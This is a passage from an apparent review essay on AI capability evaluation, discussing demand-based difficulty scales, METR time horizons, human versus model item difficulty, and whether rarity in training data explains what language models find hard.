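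They make a second estimate from the model's results on the chosen items. For each scale, they fit a logistic curve to those results and, like the ADeLe researchers, anchor it at zero success at level 20. They average the curves' predictions for each remaining item, then combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the one that seems more reliable.

The estimates based on 0.25% of the items in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. Those based on 2% of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, were off by 2.9 points on average. That could still be a large error on such a hard test, since it would be almost a third of the score if a model's true score were 10%.

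The main advantage of this method is that it works on a new benchmark before any other models have been tested on it. One of the methods Bean and colleagues compared it with needs results from 319 models. They report that their method matches or beats such methods and cuts the initial cost by a factor of more than 18. This is good evidence that the ratings are useful outside the group that created them, but weaker evidence about what makes items hard, because choosing representative items mainly requires that similar items have similar ratings.

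Some failures may have little to do with ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) also considers propensities, such as a tendency to avoid risk. One of its items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, but an overly cautious system might take the $10 and a reckless one might gamble on the $500. Success therefore requires a propensity within a certain range, which the paper models by multiplying a rising logistic curve by a falling one.

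In one study, researchers shifted the propensities of models from six families and found that propensities and abilities together predicted success better than either alone. But they designed the items to be easy and sensitive to propensities, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary benchmarks.

None of these later studies repeats the ADeLe comparison with newer models or tests demand ratings against modern embeddings on the same items. *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Scoville, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the scales to more recent systems, but to guide a model's reasoning rather than to predict its success.

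## Are the items that are hard for people also hard for models?

DeLeAn defines its levels by how many people could solve an item, so the levels can explain a machine's failures only to the extent that machines and people find the same things hard. If a system can easily do something that only one person in 100 can do, a level 3 rating won't explain any of its failures. If it struggles with something nearly everyone can do, the item's level will be 0, and its demand profile won't explain why the system struggles.

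### Errors on easy items

Before ADeLe, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2024) compared how difficult items are for people with the results of 32 language models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. It used five kinds of task, each with its own measure of difficulty for people.

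| Task | Measure of difficulty | Example | Expected human failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries | 24,427 + 7,120 | 35% |
| Unscrambling a word | Number of letters | efe | 18% |
| Naming the largest city near a place | How little known the city is | Within 27 km of Toronto | 92% |
| Answering science questions | People's judgements | Shining a light through a diamond | 37% |
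| Transforming information | Amount of text and of editing | Finding the domain in an email address | 39% |

The researchers used a survey to estimate the percentage of failures that people would expect from an average person, shown in the last column. They asked the models each question in 15 different wordings.

Every model succeeded noticeably less often on items that are harder for people. Success correlated strongly with human difficulty, except for the BLOOM models on addition. But the models also made mistakes on the easiest items. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on these, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on items of medium or high difficulty. Easy science questions were an exception, since GPT-4 answered almost all of them correctly.

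Some errors on the easiest items are unsurprising, since people expect an average person to fail about 18% of the shortest anagrams, which have three letters, like "efe". But a success rate below 60% is much worse than the roughly 82% that people expect.

Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar examples, which they call anecdotal, from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. The examples show that such errors still happened in 2024, but not how often. Today's models are much stronger.

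### Puzzles that people miss, and words that models miss

*The Shared Word* (2026) includes a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper groups Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct, then gives each model's accuracy on each group. The results for four of the smaller models are below.

| Model | No human judgement correct | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
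| Aya Expanse 32B | 18% | 26% | 37% | 47% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 9% | 12% | 7% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 13% | 15% | 25% |
| Fietje 2 Chat | 5% | 11% | 7% | 14% |

Models are generally more accurate on puzzles that more people solve, though the trend is uneven for the smaller models. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgements were wrong. Three judgements measure difficulty only roughly. If half of all people could solve a puzzle, three people would still all miss it one time in eight, so some of the 43 are probably not very hard. That can hardly explain the model's 72.5%, though. The researchers looked for a common cause among these puzzles and found none. The model just seemed better at coming up with possible answers and evaluating them.

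Some items that are easy for people are also hard for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares people and models on puzzles that ask for words meeting spelling constraints. People found "loll" 83% of the time and "illicit" 84%, while the models missed each in over 98% of attempts. The models also agreed with each other about which puzzles were hard (an average rank correlation of 0.457) more than any of them agreed with people. This comparison is imprecise because the two kinds of agreement use different units, but it suggests that the models share some difficulties that people don't have. The study proposes that one part of difficulty affects both people and models, and another comes from a model's capacity or training.

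Researchers have found something similar with *garden-path* sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers at first think the man hunted the deer. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), the order of the sentence types by average accuracy was much the same for every model as for people. Larger models matched people more closely on which individual items were harder.

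*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranks seven sentence structures by difficulty for people and for models. Larger models again tended to rank them more as people did. The main disagreement was over garden-path sentences, which models found harder than the other structures. With only seven structures, though, a correlation has to be nearly 0.8 before chance is unlikely to explain it.

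A model's strength also limits what these comparisons can show. A very weak model fails both the difficult sentences and the simple ones used for comparison, and a very strong one passes both. In either case, the results don't show which sentences are harder for the model, so there is no order of difficulty to compare with people's.

### Guessing what students find hard

Recent studies of exam items have mostly tested whether a model can estimate how hard an item is for students, rather than whether it fails the same items as they do. A model could estimate difficulty poorly and still fail the items that students fail, or estimate it well and fail none of them.

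Models' estimates of how hard items are for people are often poor. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) asked models what percentage of American pupils would correctly answer maths questions from a national assessment. The correlations with the real percentages ranged from −0.139 to 0.137. Having models play the part of students and answer the questions gave better estimates. On a large reading and writing test, the best result in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) was a weighted kappa of 0.578, from GPT-4.1. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), which concerns Brazil's national school-leaving exam, warns that a model can get the average difficulty roughly right and still put the items in the wrong order.

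These results support ADeLe's practice of having its annotator work from the rubrics' descriptions and examples rather than from guesses about how many people would succeed. They also suggest that a stronger annotator might set the levels lower, as GPT-5.4 did when it rated difficulty, although GPT-5.4 wasn't using those rubrics.

When marking students' answers, people and models may also find different questions hard. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis, finds no reliable relation between how well human markers agree on a question and how well models agree with human markers. It argues that people disagree because a question or its marking scheme is ambiguous, whereas models often make mistakes because of things like children's spelling. But the estimate is uncertain, and a moderate relation is still possible.

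### Difficulty measured in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures human difficulty only by how long a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes half the time.

METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

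log odds of success = constant − slope × log₂(human time)

This is a characteristic curve with the logarithm of time in place of a demand level. For an agent with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, each doubling of task length lowers the log odds of success by 0.6, so the agent has a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI, using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They fitted an explanatory item response model, as described by Wilson and De Boeck, with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty. Longer tasks were clearly harder overall, and the relation was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A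 system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. On held-out families of tasks, the flexible curve predicted success better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures, mostly because of systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty for the same agent. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them,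 so the difference between the two groups must be due to something other than length.

Outside software, the time humans need for a task can be a much weaker predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding and a later study of a broad range of economically useful tasks, both of which found that human time only weakly predicted AI success.

The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling rate of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate.

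### When the tasks run out

By early 2026 the best systems were passing most of METR's tasks. METR (2026) had expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because a system's limit can't be located unless it fails some items, and the same problem affects ADeLe's estimates above level 5.

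In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

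One explanation is that reinforcement learning improves models most where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and maths. Two tasks that take people equally long could then differ greatly in difficulty for a model. But differences in marking may account for part of the gap. METR found that agents score substantially lower on its software tasks when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests mark it. A fair comparison would have people and models do checkable and judgement-heavy tasks of equal length, all marked to the same standard.

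### One time scale or many demands?

DeLeAn treats the time an item takes as an extraneous dimension, called volume, whereas METR uses time as a proxy for overall difficulty. METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because of repetition, which reduces the conflict between the two approaches. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals a new problem, so the hours include a good deal of planning and reasoning.

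Time has advantages as a measure. METR can often observe it directly, whereas a language model has to judge how much logical reasoning an item requires. Time also has a natural unit, so two hours is twice one hour, even if a two-hour task isn't twice as difficult.

But a single scale can't explain why a task is hard. It also implies that longer tasks should be harder than shorter ones, in the same order for every system. A demand profile can account for one system failing a two-hour task for lack of knowledge and another failing a different two-hour task for lack of reasoning. Volume wasn't among the six most useful ratings on ADeLe's questions, which are mostly short.

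METR's tasks would be a good place to compare demand ratings with human completion time as predictors of difficulty for AI. Researchers could rate the tasks with DeLeAn and add the ratings to Nguyen and Fithian's model. GPT-5 always passes some of the tasks that take people two hours and always fails others. If the ratings helped to predict which, they would explain differences in difficulty that time can't.

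### A missing ability or a different route?

When an item is easy for people and hard for a model, the model may lack an ability that people take for granted. "Loll" could be an example, because people see its letters but a language model receives text as tokens, which may hide the spelling. Since almost everyone can spell a short word, DeLeAn would put this demand at level 0, even if it is hard for models. A new scale could cover this demand, but its levels would need some basis other than human success rates.

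The other possibility is that the demand rating describes how people reach the answer, while the model uses a different method. Carrying digits makes addition hard for people because they work column by column. A system with a calculator doesn't carry digits, so the number of carries doesn't predict its chance of success. Similarly, Sanghi and Dowe's program continued number series by checking a short list of patterns, whereas a person looks for the rule. This possibility is more damaging to the demand scales than a missing ability, which calls for an extra scale, because it means the existing levels don't describe what the system has to do.

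DeLeAn's annotators are meant to rate the minimum an item requires by any method, rather than what people's usual method requires. That is the right aim, but annotators can only consider the methods they know, and the examples in the rubrics come from human education and experience.

Some mismatches need neither explanation. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that fails when a user writes "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =". The model can evidently do the sum, so its failure has more to do with the wording. Researchers should therefore repeat an item several times, in several wordings, before interpreting a failure.

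Comparisons of human and model difficulty also need enough people per item, because noise in the human difficulty estimates weakens the correlation, just as noise in demand ratings does. If the true difficulties correlate at 0.79, but the human estimates have a reliability of 0.5 and the model estimates 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.5.

With reliable data, an experiment could separate the two explanations by supplying the ability that seems to be missing. In the spelling puzzles, researchers could give the model a list of candidate words with the letters written out one by one, and another model the same list in ordinary spelling. If writing out the letters removed most of the failures on words like "loll", and the words that stayed hard were also the ones people find hard, a missing ability would be the better explanation.

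To test whether a model solves items differently from people, researchers could change a step that people need and keep everything else the same. For example, 52,341 + 36,527 requires no carries and 58,769 + 36,547 requires four, but both sums have five-digit numbers and a five-digit answer. People should find the second harder. A model that did equally well on both kinds of sum, over many such pairs, would probably not be adding as people do. The results of Zhou and colleagues can't show whether models add as people do, because longer numbers usually need more carries, and a model's success may fall with length alone.

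Wrong answers are also evidence of how a model solves an item. Someone who forgets to carry will say that 27 + 35 is 52. If most of a model's addition mistakes were like this, it would probably be adding column by column, even if it made them far less often than people do.

Researchers could also run the same model with and without a calculator, or with and without a long chain of thought. If this changed which items were hardest, and not just how many the model passed, no single set of human-based levels could describe both versions. The demand ratings predict reasoning models' results on new benchmarks less well than GPT-4o's, as we would expect if a long chain of thought let models solve items in different ways. But those models differ from GPT-4o in many other respects, so turning reasoning on and off in one model would be a much better test.

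## Does a model's difficulty reflect cognitive demand or rarity in its training data?

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, so it gets far more practice with some things than with others. This suggests a rival explanation of difficulty. An item may be hard for a model because little in its training data resembled it, however much or little thinking the item requires. Several different things can be rare:

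- **The item.** A model that has seen a question together with its answer may repeat the answer without working it out.
- **The fact.** The question may be new, but the model may have read that Dante was born in Florence in thousands of documents, or in hardly any.
- **The answer.** Some answers are likely pieces of text whatever the question was, such as an ordinary English sentence. Others are unlikely, such as the same words in a jumbled order.
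- **The type of task.** People write far more about converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) than about multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

An item can be rare in one of these ways and common in another. The sum of two 16-digit numbers is almost certainly a new item with a new answer, but addition is a very common task.

### Counting what a model has read

Most companies don't publish their training data, so the first studies used models trained on public collections of text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested models trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile and asked the models to do simple arithmetic with it. Their measure was a *performance gap*:

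gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

The table gives results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, after eight worked examples. For the time conversions, the researchers counted how often the number appears near the unit, such as "7" near "years".

| Task | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 |
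| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 |
| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 |
| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0.0 |

GPT-J's accuracy at multiplication differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, although a model that had learned a general method should do about as well with either number. Even the "rare" numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, so the training data contained many examples of 23, but it may have contained fewer of the products. When the researchers counted how often the first number appears near the correct answer, the gap for multiplication rose to 86.0.

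Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. One confounder is that the most frequent numbers probably include small and round ones, which are also the easiest to multiply by. 10 × 37 is easier than 83 × 37, however often someone has seen the number 83. The comparison of 23 with 24 is better evidence, but it's only one pair. The zero gap for decades doesn't show that frequency is irrelevant there, because a model that gets nearly everything right can't show much of a gap.

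In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied facts instead. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both the main subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest model they tested, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, because in a manual check of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

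They then tested whether the documents were the cause. They took 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents from the C4 training collection, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the remainder. This model did much worse than one trained on all of C4 on questions that had lost many documents. It did only slightly worse on questions that had lost few, since neither model could answer many of those. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the model trained on the remainder also had less training overall, but that can't easily explain why its accuracy fell most on the questions that had lost the most documents. This is the strongest evidence in the early studies that frequency itself matters.

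Kandpal and colleagues also considered whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. But the people were given the necessary background text and the models weren't, so the comparison shows that the rare questions are no harder to understand or look up, not that people are more likely to know the answers.

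### Ciphers of equal complexity

Facts are a favourable case for the frequency hypothesis, since nobody can deduce where Dante was born. A task that a simple method can always solve is a harder test. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used *shift ciphers*, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw", and moving each letter back three places decodes it. The method is the same for all 25 possible shifts.

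Some cipher shifts are much more common online than others. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the cipher. McCoy and colleagues confirmed that these are the three most common shifts in C4, then had GPT-4 decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift. It decoded 82% of them at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3 and about half at a shift of 13. At every other shift, including 2, it decoded less than 3%.

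No plausible rating of reasoning demand would put a shift of 2 far above shifts of both 1 and 3. Frequency doesn't predict the order exactly either, because a shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4 but was harder than a shift of 1 or 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may differ from C4. Demand may also have an effect, since moving a letter 13 places takes more counting than moving it one place.

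The likelihood of the answer mattered too. At a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When the task was to reverse a list of words, accuracy fell from 97% for likely answers to 53% for unlikely ones. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from the way models learn. A system trained to predict text will favour likely text whenever its answer is uncertain. Suppose the correct answer is "staz", and a model's decoding favours it over "stay" by 10 to 1, but "stay" is 100 times more likely as a piece of text. Combining the two gives odds of 10 to 1 for "stay", so the model gets the answer wrong.

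The same group repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The answer's probability still affected accuracy, which on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared. For example, o1-preview scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at the much rarer task of forming them from the second letters.

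This could mean that o1-preview was using a general method, or only that the tasks were too easy to show a difference. To find out, the researchers made sorting harder by giving the model lists in which every word began with *i*. On these lists, it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens on the rare version of the acronym task than on the common one, although its scores on the two were nearly equal. Today's models are much stronger than o1-preview, so on such simple tasks any remaining effect of frequency would probably appear in the length of their reasoning before it appeared in their accuracy.

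### Why demanding items are usually rare

The ciphers are unusual because their frequency depends partly on historical accidents, such as Caesar's choice of a shift of 3. For most items, more demanding material is also rarer in the training data. Fewer people can write about graduate chemistry than about cooking, so there is less text about it. Long numbers take more steps to add than short ones, and each appears less often because there are far more of them. DeLeAn strengthens this connection because it defines demand levels by how few people could solve the item.

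The following invented success rates show why this makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

| | Common in training | Rare in training |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand | 95% | 85% |
| High demand | 80% | 30% |

Raising the demand lowers success by 15 points on common items and 55 points on rare ones. Making an item rare lowers success by 10 points when demand is low and 50 points when it is high. The factors therefore *interact*, meaning that each lowers success more when the other is present. We would expect this if the model could succeed either by recalling something familiar or by working the answer out, and only the rare, high-demand items made both difficult.

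An interaction can appear only because results are measured in percentages, which have less room to move near 100%. This interaction remains in log odds. Rarity lowers the log odds of success by 1.2 on the low-demand items and by 2.2 on the high-demand ones. If it had lowered them by 1.2 in both rows, the success rate in the last cell would have been about 54%.

Suppose a benchmark has 45 low-demand common items, 45 high-demand rare items, 5 low-demand rare items and 5 high-demand common items. The model will pass 94% of the low-demand items and 35% of the high-demand ones, a difference of 59 points. Someone who has only rated demand will conclude that it explains nearly everything. But the model will also pass 93.5% of the common items and 35.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 58 points, so someone who has only counted documents could conclude the same about frequency. With equal numbers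 of items in the four groups, the differences would be 35 points for demand and 30 for frequency.

Statistical adjustment can help if a benchmark contains at least some items of all four kinds, but it needs a lot of data. If demand and rarity correlate at 0.9, an ordinary regression needs about five times as many items to estimate each effect as precisely as it would if they were uncorrelated. Building the missing items is more efficient, and produces what researchers call a *crossed design*, in which every level of one factor occurs with every level of the other.

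### Varying steps, frequency and answers

Shift ciphers can cover all four combinations of low or high demand and common or rare tasks, using the number of places shifted as a rough measure of demand. In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of 1 (easy and common), 2% on a shift of 2 (easy and rare), about 51% on a shift of 13 (demanding and common) and less than 3% on a shift of 12 (demanding and rare). Frequency made a very large difference, but scores on the two rare shifts were so low that greater demand could hardly reduce them further.

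Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, avoided this problem by having models write out the decoding one letter at a time. This raised GPT-4's average accuracy to 32%, so scores had room to rise or fall. They used seven-letter words, each two tokens long, and sorted them into five groups ranging from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 decoded 100 words from each group at each of the 25 shifts.

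Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then rose towards 25. The rise makes sense because moving each letter forward one place undoes a shift of 25. The number of steps needed is therefore the smaller of the shift and 26 minus the shift, and it is greatest at 13. Yet accuracy jumped at 13, the most common shift. In a logistic regression, the number of steps, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer each had a clear effect after adjustment for the other two. Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B showed similar patterns.

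Prabhakar and colleagues give GPT-4's full results for two of the shifts. The table shows how many of the 100 words in each group it got right.

| | All letters right in the written steps | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 4, common words | 26 | 53 |
| Shift of 4, nonsense words | 21 | 8 |
| Shift of 13, common words | 16 | 70 |
| Shift of 13, nonsense words | 16 | 26 |

The written steps were correct slightly more often at the smaller shift, as a theory of demand would predict, though a difference this small could be due to chance. The final answers were correct more often at 13. For 55 of the common words at that shift, GPT-4 made a mistake in the steps and still gave the right answer. It seems to have reached the answer in another way, perhaps because it had seen so much text with a shift of 13. With nonsense words at a shift of 4, the low likelihood of the correct answer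 reduced GPT-4's accuracy, and it often decoded every letter correctly and then gave a different answer.

The jump at 13 may also be partly due to GPT-4 sometimes moving letters in the wrong direction, which does no harm at 13 because moving 13 places either way leads to the same letter. But if this were the main reason, the written steps should also have been more accurate at 13 than at 4, and they weren't.

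The experiment comes closest to the crossed design, but it covers only one task, and among the other shifts the common ones are mostly the simple ones. The demand also includes more than the number of steps. When Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same problem with numbers in place of letters, its performance was nearly perfect. GPT-4 could evidently do the arithmetic, so its difficulty was in moving through the alphabet, which a rating of logical or quantitative reasoning alone would not capture.

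### Frequent facts and frequent procedures

If frequency also affects reasoning, a model might need to have often seen the particular problem, or only others that use the same method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* using *influence functions*, which estimate how the probability of a model's response would change if a given document had more or less weight in training. Measuring a document's effect exactly would require removing it and training the model again, which would take far too much computation to do for millions of documents.

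They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and sampled 5 million documents from the data both had trained on. For each model, they ranked the documents by how much they influenced its responses to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as finding the slope between two points.

The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Each factual question depended on a mostly different set of documents. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared among the top 500, even when it was in the sample. Documents that influenced one slope problem tended to influence the others, and many explained a method or contained code that carried it out.

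These results are evidence that the models didn't solve the mathematical problems by remembering them. They don't rule out an effect of frequency, because the models may still have needed many documents about slopes. They suggest that for reasoning, the frequency of the method matters more than the frequency of the item. Consistent with this, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training on abstract, rule-based data before any ordinary text improved what models later learned from language, code and mathematics.

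Ruis and colleagues used only kinds of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. Their study therefore provides evidence about why models succeed on easy mathematics, but it can't show whether they fail harder problems because the method was rare in the training data or because it has too many steps.

### Old problems with new numbers

A simple way to test whether a model has memorized items is to change their details but keep the reasoning the same. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the 100-question test, then tested 25 models on them.

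The models did worse on the new versions. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the range of scores on the new ones. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. The researchers suggest that some of the original questions may have been in the training data, and that the models imitate reasoning steps they have seen instead of reasoning logically. The first claim could be true without the second, because a model could have memorized some of the questions and still be able to reason through new ones, less reliably.

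Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasize that each model's scores varied between versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could explain much of this variation. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions, its score will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The range would be narrower if the model always solved some templates and always failed others, but a range of 12 or 15 points is not in itself a sign of fragile reasoning. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues more generally that claims about ill-defined abilities such as reasoning need confidence intervals and hypothesis tests.

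Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open models. They used a logistic model that gives each template its own baseline difficulty, much as a Rasch model does for items, and estimates the effect of using a new version. The change in performance was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20.

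They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question. A question with the numbers 5, 12 and 240 scores 0.70 + 1.08 + 2.38 = 4.16, and one with 8, 35 and 960 scores 5.43. Once they adjusted for this score, 4 of the 8 significant changes were no longer significant.

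This weakens the case for memorization but doesn't show whether demand or rarity was responsible. Długosz and colleagues point out that larger numbers have more digits to process and also appear less often in training data, so their measure combines the two. A result that isn't significant may still be a real drop that 100 templates are too few to detect. Eight of the 20 results were significant, and we would expect only one from false alarms. But the models all answered the same questions, so a few templates with unusually hard new versions could have affected many models at once.

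The researchers then changed the instructions and worked examples in the prompt, but not the questions. For five of the eight models, the change in performance was no longer significant with any of the four new prompts. If those models had been relying on memory of the original questions, it should still have helped them.

In another test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, and performance fell by up to 65%. They suggest that the models had learned from problems that contain only the necessary information. But such a remark also changes the item's demands, because the solver must identify the relevant information, which DeLeAn has a scale for. It can also make the question ambiguous. If a problem about a shop's stock mentions that some of the goods are damaged, a careful reader might subtract them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a test of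 frontier models from 2026, found that the models still failed mainly when the remark was ambiguous and had no trouble with the other remarks. It concludes that these models handle elementary arithmetic robustly, whether or not the 2024 models did.

### A guess at rarity

ADeLe's atypicality scale is meant to account for familiarity, which the preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* treats as a confounder of the other demands. The researchers were right to include it, but the scale has several weaknesses as a measure of frequency in training data.

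One problem is that the rarity ratings are GPT-4o's guesses and aren't based on any counts. The guesses may be reasonably good, but an item can look unusual because it is complicated. If GPT-4o tended to rate complicated items as rarer, the ratings would partly measure demand, and adjusting for them would remove some of the effect the researchers want to study.

The rubric also combines the rarity of the item with that of the task. It places the sum of two very long numbers at level 3 because addition is so common, although that exact sum has probably never appeared anywhere. An olympiad problem is at level 2, but it could be online word for word with a full solution, and memorizing that would help a model far more than general practice at addition would help with the long sum. The rubric leaves out the probability of the answer, which had a large effect on performance on ciphers and was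 the effect that persisted most clearly in o1-preview.

Atypicality also changes over time. After publication, an item becomes less atypical as people copy and discuss it, while the logical reasoning it requires stays the same. An atypicality rating from 2025 may therefore be too high for a model trained in 2026, especially since the ADeLe items are public.

An assessor can predict models' success using only the three extraneous dimensions (atypicality, volume and unguessability). The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* treats this as evidence that contamination and the other two effects account for much of that success. The result doesn't show this for contamination, because it doesn't separate atypicality from the other two dimensions, and atypical items may be hard for other reasons. In the full assessor, atypicality ranked only tenth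 in importance among the 19 ratings, although correlations with other scales may have made it look less important than it is.

Researchers could check the scale by drawing a sample of items from each level and searching a large public collection of text for several things:

- exact or nearly exact copies of the item, with and without the answer
- documents that mention both the main subject of the question and the answer, as in the trivia study
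- examples of the same type of task, which people would have to identify by hand in a sample of documents, as McCoy and colleagues did for ciphers

They could also use a small language model to estimate how probable the answer's text is. If atypicality measures what it is supposed to, its levels should follow these counts even among items with the same reasoning and knowledge demands. The researchers could then replace the atypicality rating with the counts in the assessor and see whether its predictions improved.

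The collection needn't be the one a company used to train its model. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for the same trivia questions in five collections, and the rank correlations between them ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Counts for whole benchmark items may not agree as closely. The Pile dates from 2020 and can't contain a question written in 2024, so a search for copies would need a recent collection. The search would also miss some paraphrases, which can help a model almost as much as the original wording.

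### When rarity is the demand

For knowledge items, the two explanations may be compatible. Remembering where Dante was born takes no reasoning. People can answer if they have come across the fact often enough, and models can answer if it appeared often enough in their training data. Few people have read a fact that appears in few documents, so by DeLeAn's definition it should be at a high level. Document counts would then explain why items at high levels of the knowledge scales are hard.

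I think this reply is largely right, but it works better for the definition of the levels than for the rubrics, which follow stages of education. The birthday of a minor local official is rare in text and very few people know it, but learning it doesn't require a degree. The basic equations of quantum mechanics are university material, but they appear in many documents. Models should recall the equations more easily than the birthday. If document counts predicted success on items like these much better than the education levels did, the knowledge rubrics would need to change.

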